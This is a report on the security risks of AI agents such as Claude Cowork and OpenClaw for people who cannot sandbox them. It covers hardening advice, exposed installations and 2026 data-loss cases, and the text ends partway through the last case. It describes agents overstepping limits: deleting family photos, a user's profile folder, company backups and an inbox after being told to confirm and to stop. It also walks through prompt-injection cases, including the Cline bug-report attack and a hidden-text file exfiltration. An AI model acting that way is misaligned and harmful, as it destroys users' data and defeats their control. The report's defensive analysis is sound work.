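# Protecting non-expert users who cannot sandbox their own AI agents

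## What an AI agent can reach on an ordinary person's computer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as editing files, running commands or sending email, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers. Programmers were the first large group to use agents, and many of them know how to confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks it can reach. During 2026, the makers of agents turned to everybody else, including people who do not know how to set up a sandbox. The risk to these people depends on what an unconfined agent can reach.

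Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, is one of two products that recur in the debate. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) describes it as the technical power of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software engineers, packaged for everyday users. The user types a request into a chat window, and Cowork works across files, calendar, email, messaging apps and the web. It began as a program on the user's own computer, but Anthropic has since moved most of the work to its servers.

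OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent that developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can act without being asked. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life".

### From a sentence to a command

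Agents of this kind run in a loop. A program on the computer or on a server sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call (the name of a tool and the details it needs). The program runs the call, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The model only produces text, so any access to the disk goes through the program.

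The line between chatbot and agent is blurry in practice. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, an OpenAI agent originally built for coding, used at least one tool during one week in June. The figure for ordinary ChatGPT was 21.9%.

Suppose someone with a Mac types "tidy my desktop and delete temporary files". This is a realistic request: in Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), the company recalls people who had never opened a terminal (the window for typed commands) using Claude Code to organise folders and remove duplicate files. The loop might run like this:

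1. The model calls for a list of what is there, and the program runs `ls -la ~/Desktop`. Sixty names come back.
2. The model calls for a new folder and moves the screenshots into it, with `mkdir` and `mv`. Nothing is lost so far, although the user may have to hunt for a picture.
3. Now the model needs to settle what "temporary" means. A file ending in `.tmp` is a fair bet. A folder called "temp" is harder, because plenty of people give that name to the place where they drop things they mean to file properly one day.
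4. The model goes by the name, and the program runs `rm -r ~/Desktop/temp`. The command removes the folder and everything in it, and it bypasses the Trash.

The user's request did not list any files or say that anything should be permanently deleted. The agent added both at the fourth step, in a line of code that would probably have made a programmer stop. The user may never see that line, or may see it without knowing that `rm` deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

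### Inherited access

The program could run that last command because desktop operating systems mostly give permissions to accounts, so a program can do nearly everything that the person who starts it may do. An agent inherits this access, which security writers call ambient authority. A word processor has it too, but it deletes a folder only when somebody selects that folder and deletes it. An agent can use that access to do anything suggested by a sentence it reads or misreads. macOS asks for permission before a program first opens the Desktop or Documents folder, but a user who wants the desktop tidied will agree, and that approval covers everything in the folder.

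An AI agent on an ordinary person's computer can reach their documents and saved logins. Damage to files in synced folders spreads, because services such as iCloud Drive and Dropbox copy changes, including deletions, to the user's other devices. Browsers store cookies, small files that websites use to recognize a user who has already signed in, and other programs keep keys and tokens in their settings files. OpenClaw gathers many such credentials in one place. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that anyone who finds a misconfigured OpenClaw control page on the internet can read every credential the agent uses. He said a cursory search had turned up hundreds of exposed servers.

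Some vendors now offer access to logins as a feature. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots, which the company sells as proactive personal assistants, can sign in to websites through a password manager.

The open browser may be the most sensitive item on an ordinary person's computer, because it is already logged in to the bank, the doctor and the employer. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude, when it runs in a side panel of the Chrome browser, can see the page the user is on, "including pages behind a login". In computer use, the mode in which the agent takes screenshots, clicks and types, the page warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and what's on your screen". Claude asks before it uses each application, but a link it clicks in a permitted application can open in one the user never approved. Anthropic says that add-ons that run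 on the computer itself have "the same permissions as any other program you run".

Cowork can access only the folders the user has connected, so its file access is much narrower than that of OpenClaw running under the owner's account. But connecting the whole Documents folder because it is the easiest to find removes most of that difference.

### Mistakes and prompt injection

An agent can cause damage in two ways. It can make a mistake, choosing the wrong action even though the request is honest and everything it reads is harmless, as with the "temp" folder. Or somebody else can steer it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for someone other than the user. Either can lead to overreach, an action beyond what the user's task called for.

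Injection works because the user's request, the contents of an email and the text of a web page all reach the model as parts of one conversation, and the model cannot identify with certainty which instructions the user has authorised. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the day's emails, one of which contains an order to ignore earlier instructions and transfer $1,000 to a stranger's account. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise such text and scans incoming content for it, but still puts the chance of an attack above zero.

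The same help page sorts tools into read tools, which bring content in, and write tools, which change something by sending, deleting, clicking or running. A successful injection needs both, because the agent must read something from outside the sources the user trusts and be able to take an action that hurts the user. An agent that reads a poisoned email but can only display a summary may display a bad one, but it can't transfer money. If an agent can make transfers but never reads anything a stranger wrote, the stranger can't give it instructions. Anthropic first states this as a strict requirement and then says, more loosely, that removing one condition makes attacks "more difficult". The looser wording is probably right, since the line between trusted and untrusted sources is not always clear. The desktop in the example is the user's own, but the PDF on it came from a website, so an agent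 that opens the PDF to check whether it is temporary is reading text written by a stranger.

Simon Willison, a software developer, has a well-known version of the rule for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Krebs on Security quotes his warning that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. An email assistant has all three as soon as it is set up. Willison's rule covers only theft, and an attacker who wants to destroy files doesn't need the agent to send anything out.

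Injection attacks also happen outside the laboratory. In January 2026 an attacker opened a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and wrote an instruction to install a package in the report's title. Cline's makers used an AI agent to sort incoming reports, and it read the title. With the help of several further vulnerabilities, the attacker got the package into an official update. According to Krebs on Security, thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full system access. Their owners had only installed the update and had never agreed to OpenClaw.

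An agent can do damage by mistake with a single write tool and no attacker, which is much less than a prompt injection requires. A protection against one of these hazards may do very little against the other. Cutting an agent off from the web, or filtering every email for hidden instructions, would not have protected the "temp" folder. A model that never misjudges a folder name could still follow malicious instructions in a well-written email.

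### Who counts as a non-expert user

In this report, a non-expert user is someone who cannot reasonably be expected to configure isolation, limit credentials or judge a technical command. The definition deliberately leaves out occupation. It will usually cover a surgeon or a tax lawyer, and it may cover a designer who builds websites all day but has never needed to set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

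Directing an agent also takes different skills from containing one. Anthropic has used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study whether people without formal coding experience can steer an agent through complex technical work. Evidence that they can would reveal little about whether they can limit what the agent does to their computers. Someone can describe the spreadsheet they want, check that the totals are right, and have no idea what the agent installed along the way. If anything, success at directing agents widens this gap, because it brings people into technical work whose side effects they cannot recognize.

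Some people cannot isolate their agents, so a guide that starts with installing a virtual machine doesn't help them. Others could but don't. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, as saying he would not be comfortable running these agents without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, but that he thinks "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". It is unclear from his remark how many of them knew the risk. Some hobbyists clearly did. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mac Mini computers sold out as people bought separate machines for OpenClaw. Expertise doesn't guarantee safety either, as a director of AI safety at Meta watched OpenClaw mass-delete her inbox.

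Vendors also owe some buyers an agent they do not have to sandbox themselves, whatever their skills. That can include Wilson when he only wants a holiday booked. The case is strongest when the vendor has said that no knowledge is required. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* tells readers that they need not know how to code, or even what an "agent" is. A company that sells on those terms can hardly make safe use depend on knowing both. Users may still have to learn something, as drivers must learn to drive without understanding engines. It seems fair to ask anyone to choose which folder to share, but not to set firewall rules.

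The right remedy depends on why someone hasn't isolated their agent. An easier installer would help people who could do it but haven't bothered. People who can't tell whether the installer worked need protection that is already on when they get the product.

### Who uses agents now

Most evidence on users comes from vendors, who classify people by the work they do, so it can only hint at how many are non-experts in the sense above. In the best-known figure, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reported in July 2026 that more than 90% of Cowork use was outside software development. The figure is based on a sample of 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026. Business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and combining scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4%, content creation and copywriting 16.4%, and software development 8.7%.

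The headline figure slightly overstates the share of non-technical work, because Anthropic counted "DevOps and infrastructure", the running of servers and software releases, as a separate category at 7%. Excluding both technical categories leaves about 84% of sessions. The sample also covers organisations rather than private individuals, and some of the staff in it will have an IT department to set limits for them. The figures are still good evidence that most work in Cowork requires no technical skill.

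OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported on 2 June 2026 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers, or roughly a million people. Later that month, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the number of non-developer users had grown 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold in organisations since August 2025. These multiples are so large mostly because the starting numbers were tiny. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

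That picture was soon out of date. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general multi-step tasks. Within two weeks, it and Codex together had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September, they had more than 35 million, compared with more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT as a whole, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is still only about three agent users for every hundred ChatGPT users. *Agents Unleashed* counted millions of OpenClaw installations within days of it catching on in late January, even though it had no company's sales force behind it.

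People are also giving agents longer jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of personal Codex users who sent at least one task that would have taken an experienced human eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. They used a model to judge task length and sampled only users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A job of that size can involve many commands, and few people will watch them run.

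The newest products are aimed at households. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and starting a refund request for a television once the user approves. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the move as part of a contest with Meta's rival agent. Anthropic is merging Cowork into the ordinary Claude app. Users no longer pick between "Chat" and "Cowork". Claude instead determines whether a message calls for a quick answer or a task, so some people will start using an agent without having chosen one.

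## What the usual safety advice asks of the user

Security writers mostly agree on how to run an AI agent safely. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* gives the standard advice, which is to isolate the agent, give it narrow credentials, limit its network connections and review what it has done. TechRadar considers OpenClaw unsafe by default, but reports that developers have run it securely with these measures.

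Each measure is much easier to state than to carry out. Isolation usually means using a container, a sandbox that shares the computer's operating system kernel but has its own view of files and processes. A scoped credential is a key or login token that allows only specified actions on specified data.

| Advice | What the user must know | What the user must decide | What the user must keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
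| Run the agent in a container | How to install one, and how to check that the agent is inside it | Which folders to share with it | Updates to the container and the agent |
| Use scoped credentials | Where the agent stores keys, and what each permission allows | Which accounts and actions the agent needs | Replacing keys and withdrawing old permissions |
| Restrict outgoing connections | How programs reach the internet, and how to write a rule that blocks them | Which addresses to allow | The list of addresses, as tasks change |
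| Watch for suspicious behaviour | What the agent normally does, and what an attack looks like | When to stop a task | Attention, or regular reading of logs |

The container alone requires many settings. For Docker, the best-known container program, TechRadar tells readers to run the agent without administrator rights, make the container's main file system read-only, remove its special Linux privileges, share only the folders it needs, and make its control page reachable only from the computer itself. A firewall may not protect a user who gets a setting wrong, because Docker routes traffic around the usual firewall rules. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* provides the missing rules as text to add to the end of a system file. Readers must then write a matching set for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. If they name the wrong network interface, the computer may "silently skip" the rule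 that keeps strangers out.

Auth0, which sells login software, says turning on OpenClaw's sandbox is "as easy as a couple of line changes" in a settings file, but that holds only for people who already know how to edit one.

TechRadar wrote its list for IT managers, operations leads and developers. The problem arises when non-expert users ask how to be safe and get the same list.

### A hardening guide from start to finish

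*How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, by Lucktemberg, who writes about AI security, may be the most thorough guide for hobbyists. It has 32 steps in three tiers. He allows at least 90 minutes for reading and seven to nine hours to do every step by hand, then an hour of maintenance a month. He thinks most people should stop after the second tier, which means 19 steps, five or six hours of work, and 30 to 45 minutes of maintenance a month. These are minimum times for people comfortable with Linux, and he tells anyone still learning to double them.

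The first tier, which he calls the minimum for running OpenClaw at all, goes like this:

1. **Steps 1 to 3.** The reader rents a server, logs in by typed command, creates a user, pastes a cryptographic key into a file and turns off password logins. A badly pasted key can lock them out of their own server. They then set up a firewall and install Tailscale, which links a person's devices in a private network.
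2. **Steps 4 to 6.** They install OpenClaw and the software it runs on, check a version number, and set file permissions with codes such as 600, which lets only the owner read or change a file.
3. **Step 7.** They edit the settings of the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that accepts connections.
4. **Steps 8 to 10.** They list the folders the agent may and may not open, encrypt its credentials and update everything.
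5. **Steps 11 and 12.** They connect only "burner" accounts, created for the agent and safe to lose, and require approval before a stranger can message it.
6. **Steps 13 and 14.** They run OpenClaw's own security audit, fix whatever it flags, and look for `127.0.0.1` in a line of output. If it shows `0.0.0.0` instead, the gateway is listening on every network the server belongs to.

In the second tier, the reader lists every command the agent may run, restricts the permissions of connected accounts and schedules a weekly check. The third adds containers and a filter for outgoing traffic. Several of its tests are supposed to fail, so the reader has to know which error messages show that the protection is working. The reader is also expected to read every line of an add-on's source code before installing it.

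Even someone who follows the guide exactly can end up with faults they can't see. In step 7, Lucktemberg has readers trust four broad ranges of private addresses as proxies (programs that pass on connections from elsewhere), but OpenClaw now tells people to define trusted proxies narrowly. The same step sets a safety switch that no longer does anything, because OpenClaw has since retired it.

Two other faults were there from the start. One of the encryption options in step 9 saves an encrypted copy of the main settings file and restores it each time the agent starts. Step 12 then changes the original file, so unless the reader thinks to encrypt it again, the next start undoes the change. (OpenClaw's current default for strangers' messages matches the lost setting.) The second fault is in the weekly check, which tests whether the agent is announcing itself on the local network. The first half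 of that command suppresses its own output, so the second half has nothing to search and the warning can never appear. A programmer might notice this, but someone who is just pasting commands would see a clean report and feel reassured.

Lucktemberg also offers a script that applies all three tiers in 10 to 15 minutes. That saves most of a day, but the user still has to start it from a command line, point it at a server and do the monthly upkeep.

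His most useful advice for a non-expert user takes no technical skill. He lists what nobody should connect to OpenClaw, however well protected it is: main email accounts, banks, password managers, work accounts, cryptocurrency, and health or government portals. He also tells readers who find the guide overwhelming to skip OpenClaw. The newsletter writer who published the guide was still working through its steps while running three agents every day.

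### The mismatch as an argument

Guides like this suggest a general argument against relying on the standard advice:

1. The advice protects people only if they follow it correctly.
2. Following it correctly takes technical skill.
3. Companies sell agents to people who lack that skill.
4. So the advice does not protect those people.

Following only part of the advice sometimes helps a lot. A copy of the files on an external drive is useful after a clean-up goes wrong, even if the owner did nothing else. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, recommend paying for the model with prepaid credit, because the service stops when the money runs out. Isolation and network rules depend more on being set up completely. A container that shares the whole home folder does little to protect the files in it, and OpenClaw's exposed installations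 suggest that half-finished isolation can create new vulnerabilities.

The advice also varies in how much skill it requires. Most people who use email can open a second account, although they may not want an assistant that can't see the first one. For the rest of the advice, Zheng and colleagues describe three obstacles: people don't recognise the risk, don't know what to do about it, or can't carry it out. A warning helps with the first and plain instructions with the second. Someone who has never opened a terminal may recognise the risk and know what to do, but still be unable to do it.

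Even experts skip precautions. Willison (2026) admits in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* to habitually running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off.

The claim about sales fits Claude Cowork, which Anthropic markets to people who cannot code. It does not fit OpenClaw well, because OpenClaw is free and its creator, Steinberger, tried to discourage novices. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes his warning that "Most non-techies should not install this." Lucktemberg says they install it anyway because a YouTube video made it look cool. The question of who is protected applies to everyone the product reaches, whether or not anyone sold it to them.

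The conclusion is too strong, because someone else can follow the advice on the user's behalf. According to Willison, Cowork comes with a file sandbox already set up, so the user need not know what a sandbox is. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly, the penetration tester who warned about OpenClaw's control pages, likewise calls on the people who build agents to provide better permissions and sandboxes, so that a successful attack does limited damage. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that technical safeguards don't protect non-expert users who have to set them up themselves. The same safeguards may protect these users well when somebody competent has set them up.

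### Being told to watch

Anthropic handled isolation in Cowork but left some of the monitoring to the user. When Cowork came out, Anthropic told users on its help page to "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), the security firm PromptArmor made the same objection that week. It added that Anthropic was telling people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops.

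The objection seems right. To recognise a suspicious action, a person needs some idea of what a normal one looks like, and a new user of Cowork has none. Some attacks would also look normal to an expert at a glance. In a test by PromptArmor's researchers, hidden text in a document made Cowork send a private file to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network restrictions allowed the transfer because they treated the address as trusted, and a user checking for strange web addresses would have found none.

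Anthropic has since improved the wording, and now tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It suggests they ask instead whether Claude is opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked. These questions are much fairer, because someone who asked for their holiday photos to be sorted can see that a tax return has nothing to do with that task.

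The original instruction is still on the page, though, just above the new one. The better questions also work only while somebody is watching. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't monitor scheduled tasks in real time, and that Claude could act on a malicious instruction before they notice. Willison credits the company for being honest in its warnings. These can help people decide whether to use Cowork, but they do little once a task is running.

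### OpenClaw's exposed installations

OpenClaw is an agent that large numbers of people have to secure themselves. Its owner controls it through a web page, and an installation is exposed when anyone on the internet can load that page. Exposure can do more than leak credentials, the danger O'Reilly warned about. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, describes how a security researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January 2026 also gained full control of a container by sending the agent requests in its chat window.

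Within two weeks the reported number had grown from hundreds to tens of thousands. Articles quote several figures, which go back to a few scanning companies that counted different things:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Censys searched for two page titles that predated the name OpenClaw. The project had adopted that name the previous day, so the search would have missed pages that already carried it.
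- Cruz, who works for the security company Bitsight, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. He added up every distinct installation seen in daily scans, including any that had since gone offline. He looked only at OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel on which it normally accepts connections.
- SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives more than 40,000 for the first 24 hours of scanning. SecurityScorecard recognised installations by their page icons, security certificates and domain names, as *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) explains. It found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) uses the lower figure and Techzine the higher one, but both describe the same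 research.
- *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a February story from The Register, also relies on SecurityScorecard, which keeps a live count on a dashboard. The company attributes the growth to new people installing OpenClaw.

These totals count installations that can be reached from the internet, whether or not they are protected by a password. Censys found that most of the pages it could reach still required a token, a kind of password. TechRadar mentions nearly a thousand installations with no authentication at all, which is far fewer than 135,000 but still serious for the people affected. TechRadar also cites more than 17,500 exposed installations affected by one flaw. That number probably comes from Hunt.io, another scanning company, which published *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) on 3 February.

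#### The defaults then and now

According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default settings, saying that it automatically listened on every network interface, including the public internet. Censys says that OpenClaw listened only on the user's own computer by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which checked the code, largely resolves the dispute. An ordinary installation was local-only, but the Docker setup that came with OpenClaw listened on every interface.

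So people who installed it the ordinary way must have changed something. According to Cruz, they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and the setup program offered a setting that allowed wider access. If they chose it, the control page blocked them, but the error message included another setting that would lift the block. Others put a proxy in front of OpenClaw, which made every visitor appear to be on the same computer as OpenClaw and could remove the need for a password. Versions released before the last name change could run without authentication. The version Cruz tested required a password or token but accepted the single letter "a".

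OpenClaw is stricter today. On an ordinary computer it still listens locally. If the owner opens it to other devices, it won't start without authentication, and setup generates a long token automatically. It also rejects connections through a proxy that the owner hasn't configured, which closes the loophole Cruz described. Users don't need to understand proxies to get these protections, but they do need to update. According to the code analysis, 78% of the installations SecurityScorecard found still carried one of OpenClaw's older names.

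Inside a container, OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default because container networking requires it. The user's container and firewall settings then determine whether strangers can connect. A user who follows the standard advice to use a container therefore loses the local-only default and has to restore that protection by hand.

OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can reach the agent more tightly than what the agent can do. The current version of its *Security* page calls the defaults "conservative" and says that people who keep them are in good shape. But an earlier, longer version says that users have to turn on the sandbox themselves and that commands run without approval prompts by default. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience.

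#### What exposure does not show

The scans don't show whether the owners were novices. Cruz found that the installations were most often on rented cloud servers, and Censys found at least 30% of them on Alibaba's cloud, though it suspects its view was skewed. Renting a server takes some skill, although a good video tutorial may be enough. Cruz also traced some installations to healthcare, finance and government organisations.

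If anything, this weakens the case for the standard advice. Running the agent on a rented server keeps it off the user's own computer, as Lucktemberg and TechRadar recommend. Many of the owners had apparently followed this advice but then got the network settings wrong. Less experienced users would probably do no better.

Exposure also does not prove that anyone suffered harm. The break-in that MITRE describes was a researcher's demonstration. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of installations as open to an attacker running commands on them, but its vice-president for threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, spoke mostly of what attackers would want to do. The best evidence of attempted attacks is a decoy installation, cited by Cruz, that drew its first probes within minutes, some from people who had clearly read OpenClaw's code. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security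 Breaches* (2026) refers to confirmed data breaches in several countries, but the summary is AI-generated and deserves little weight without a named case.

The scans also missed people who were at risk. Zheng and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 that needed only one click on a malicious link. OpenClaw would then connect to an address in the link and send its authentication token there, which gave the attacker control of the agent. Because the victim's own browser made the connection, the attack worked even on installations that kept the default network settings and listened only locally. Installing the update fixed the flaw.

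### Plain words, help from the agent, and a spare computer

Defenders of the standard advice can reply that the problem is how experts explain it. Zheng and colleagues make the most serious attempt to explain it better. They describe seven risks in everyday language (excessive privileges, poisoned add-ons, prompt injection, destructive mistakes, leaked credentials, runaway costs and faulty updates) and give an action for each on a one-page card. Some actions are plain, such as backing up important data before a risky task, but others are not, even though the card is meant for non-technical users. The advice on storing keys, for example, includes "Use global .env + main json".

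Plain language can also pass on a mistake more effectively. OpenClaw says that sandboxing is opt-in, and a Linux installation failed Zheng and colleagues' own scan because sandbox mode was off. Yet their paper says that recent versions of OpenClaw automatically run commands in a sandbox when one is available and the user hasn't configured anything, so a trusting reader would think the protection was already there.

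Zheng and colleagues tested Aegis4All, a free add-on made of written instructions for the agent, on ten volunteers with no background in computing. Few writers of safety guides test their advice on users. The volunteers typed "safe check" to start a scan, then worked through the suggested repairs. All ten completed the scan and fixed something. Fixing everything depended on understanding the repair guides. Six of the seven volunteers who understood them did so, and none of the three who found them confusing did. The average security score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100.

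That is encouraging, since it shows that some non-expert users can improve their settings with help. But the study was small and had no control group, and the scores come from the add-on's own scan. Nobody attacked the installations before and after to see whether the repairs made a difference. The volunteers' confidence in their ability to configure the software rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, the lowest of the eight items measured both before and after.

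Aegis4All also tests whether the agent can do the technical work itself. It can do some of it, but on both test machines the add-on did not move OpenClaw to a standard user account, because doing so would have shut the agent down partway through. On the Windows machine, OpenClaw was running as administrator, so the first item on the paper's own card was left undone. OpenClaw's built-in repair command is also "intentionally narrow". It tightens group access, file permissions and logging, but doesn't turn on the sandbox.

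Much of what Aegis4All adds is 146 lines of behavioural rules in files that the agent reads at the start of each session. OpenClaw describes such instructions as "soft guidance" and relies on tool settings and sandboxes for firm limits. Asking an agent to confine itself also has a deeper problem, because an agent that can tighten its own settings can usually loosen them too. When Cruz asked his own copy of OpenClaw for its secret key to an AI service, it searched the computer until it found the key and gave it to him.

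A ready-made configuration does not rely on the agent's judgement. OpenClaw publishes one under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", and pasting it in may well take about a minute. It keeps the gateway local and blocks commands, file access and automation, so the agent can no longer do tasks such as tidying a desktop. OpenClaw suggests turning tools back on selectively, but then the user must again decide which ones are safe.

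A cheap separate computer may be the best of these answers. TechRadar rates a dedicated Mac Mini or Raspberry Pi as only "medium" for isolation, below a container or virtual machine, but for a non-expert it could easily provide better isolation than either. They can see that the second computer is separate, can't accidentally share their whole Documents folder with it by mistyping a line, and can erase it if something goes wrong. Lucktemberg estimates that old hardware uses $5 to $10 of electricity a month. He allows four or five hours for a manual setup, but most of that time goes to hardening steps, and even without them the files on the main computer are out of easy reach.

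The spare machine protects only what the user keeps off it. It normally shares the home network with the user's other devices, and Lucktemberg covers separating them only in his most advanced tier. Accounts are a bigger problem, because people want an assistant that can read their email and manage their calendar. A separate computer with burner accounts is quite safe but not very useful. If the owner signs in to their real email on it, the agent can read and send mail from that account just as it could on the laptop.

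## Reported cases of lost data and what got it back

Most people will run an agent on the computer and accounts they already use, whatever the guides recommend. If the agent deletes the wrong data, they need a way to recover it.

An action is reversible if the user can restore what was there before with an acceptable amount of time, effort and money. The expected loss from a hazard is the chance of the event multiplied by the damage it does. Containers, approval prompts and better models are forms of prevention, which lowers that chance. Backups lower the damage by making actions reversible. They help as much after a prompt injection as after a misread folder name, and the user doesn't have to know which happened.

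It only helps when the damage can be reversed, though. Nobody can take back a private file that an attacker has copied, and a sent email or bank transfer is nearly as hard to undo.

### Where the other copy is

Users can recover from small mistakes with the Trash, a backup folder on the same disk, or the local history kept by Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their work. But an agent that can delete a file can usually delete these copies too.

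A copy that the agent cannot reach survives whatever the agent does to the computer. This could be an unplugged external drive or the version history that a service such as Dropbox keeps on its own servers. A drive that stays plugged in may not be safe. Without a copy, the user has to rely on recovery software, which may not work.

Whether an agent can destroy a backup depends more on the agent's permissions than on where the backup is stored. Windows can keep "shadow copies", earlier states of a disk, on that same disk, and a program without administrator rights normally can't remove them. But an agent with the login to a distant server may easily destroy the backups there. This seems to have happened to a company called PocketOS in April 2026. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that three months of customer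 data had vanished in nine seconds. Crane had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with a Claude model. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent was fixing a test system when it came across an access token for the company's infrastructure, and it reportedly deleted the backups together with the live data.

### How a deletion gets past the Trash

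When someone drags a file to the Trash on a Mac, the Finder moves it to a hidden folder, where it stays intact until someone empties the Trash. The Recycle Bin in Windows works in much the same way. Both are features of the desktop, and the `rm` command bypasses them. It has the operating system remove the file's name from its folder, and once nothing else refers to the contents, the system treats the space as free.

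Agents do much of their work by command, so they tend to delete files by command too. The form most often seen in the news is `rm -rf`, where the `f` makes the command run without asking for confirmation. The deleted contents can stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so recovery software sometimes works. It works less often on modern solid-state drives, because the operating system reports freed space to the drive, which may clear it soon afterwards.

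An agent can move a file to the Trash by command as easily as it can delete it. Using the Trash would take up some disk space, but it would make many now-permanent deletions recoverable without requiring the user to learn anything.

Syncing spreads a deletion or a bad edit to every copy of a file, so a synced folder can't replace a backup, even though it keeps files in more than one place. The sync program can't distinguish an agent's changes from the owner's, because both use the same account.

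People recover lost files through a separate feature of Dropbox, iCloud Drive and similar services, which keep deleted files for a limited time, typically about a month on personal plans. Some also keep earlier versions of changed files. An agent that can only reach the folder on the computer can't shorten that period, but one that is signed in to the service's website might also be able to erase the deleted files kept there.

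### Six losses in 2026

A real case closely resembles the earlier story of the "temp" folder. In February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, it used terminal commands to delete a folder with about 15 years of family photos. Davidov later said that Apple's support staff had helped him recover the files through an iCloud feature. The job required access to the desktop, and the photos were evidently within the area he had opened to the agent. It is unclear why the agent picked that folder. Davidov's technical skill is also unclear, since a venture capitalist may or may not be able to read a terminal command.

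In the same month, the Meta safety director lost emails to OpenClaw. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and that it did not stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that stepping in after the agent has started may be too late. Most mail services put deleted messages in a bin first, so she may have been able to restore them, but that is a guess.

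In early August a developer on Reddit described asking Claude Opus 5 for a backup and losing their profile folder, which holds a user's documents, settings and desktop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent seems to have confused two spellings of the same folder. It was typing Unix-style commands on a Windows computer, where `C:\Users` can also be written as `/c/Users`. It took the second spelling for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted it with `rm -rf`. The agent then reported, "Sorry, typo." There is no word of a recovery, and someone who asks for a backup may well not have another one.

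Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often uses agents, lost 700 GB later that month. His agents had been leaving junk in `/tmp`, the computer's folder for temporary files. As Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* tells it, he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would confine each agent to its own folder there and clean up after it. The events went like this:

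1. Fable proposed code to detect agents that were still running, so that the script would not delete files in use. Guillemot told it that the result was far too complicated.
2. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script.
3. Anthropic's software judged the script risky and downgraded the model to Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 ran a safety test that involved the deletion command, `/tmp` and Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's own files. The headline blames a "fatal variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program have used one name for different things.

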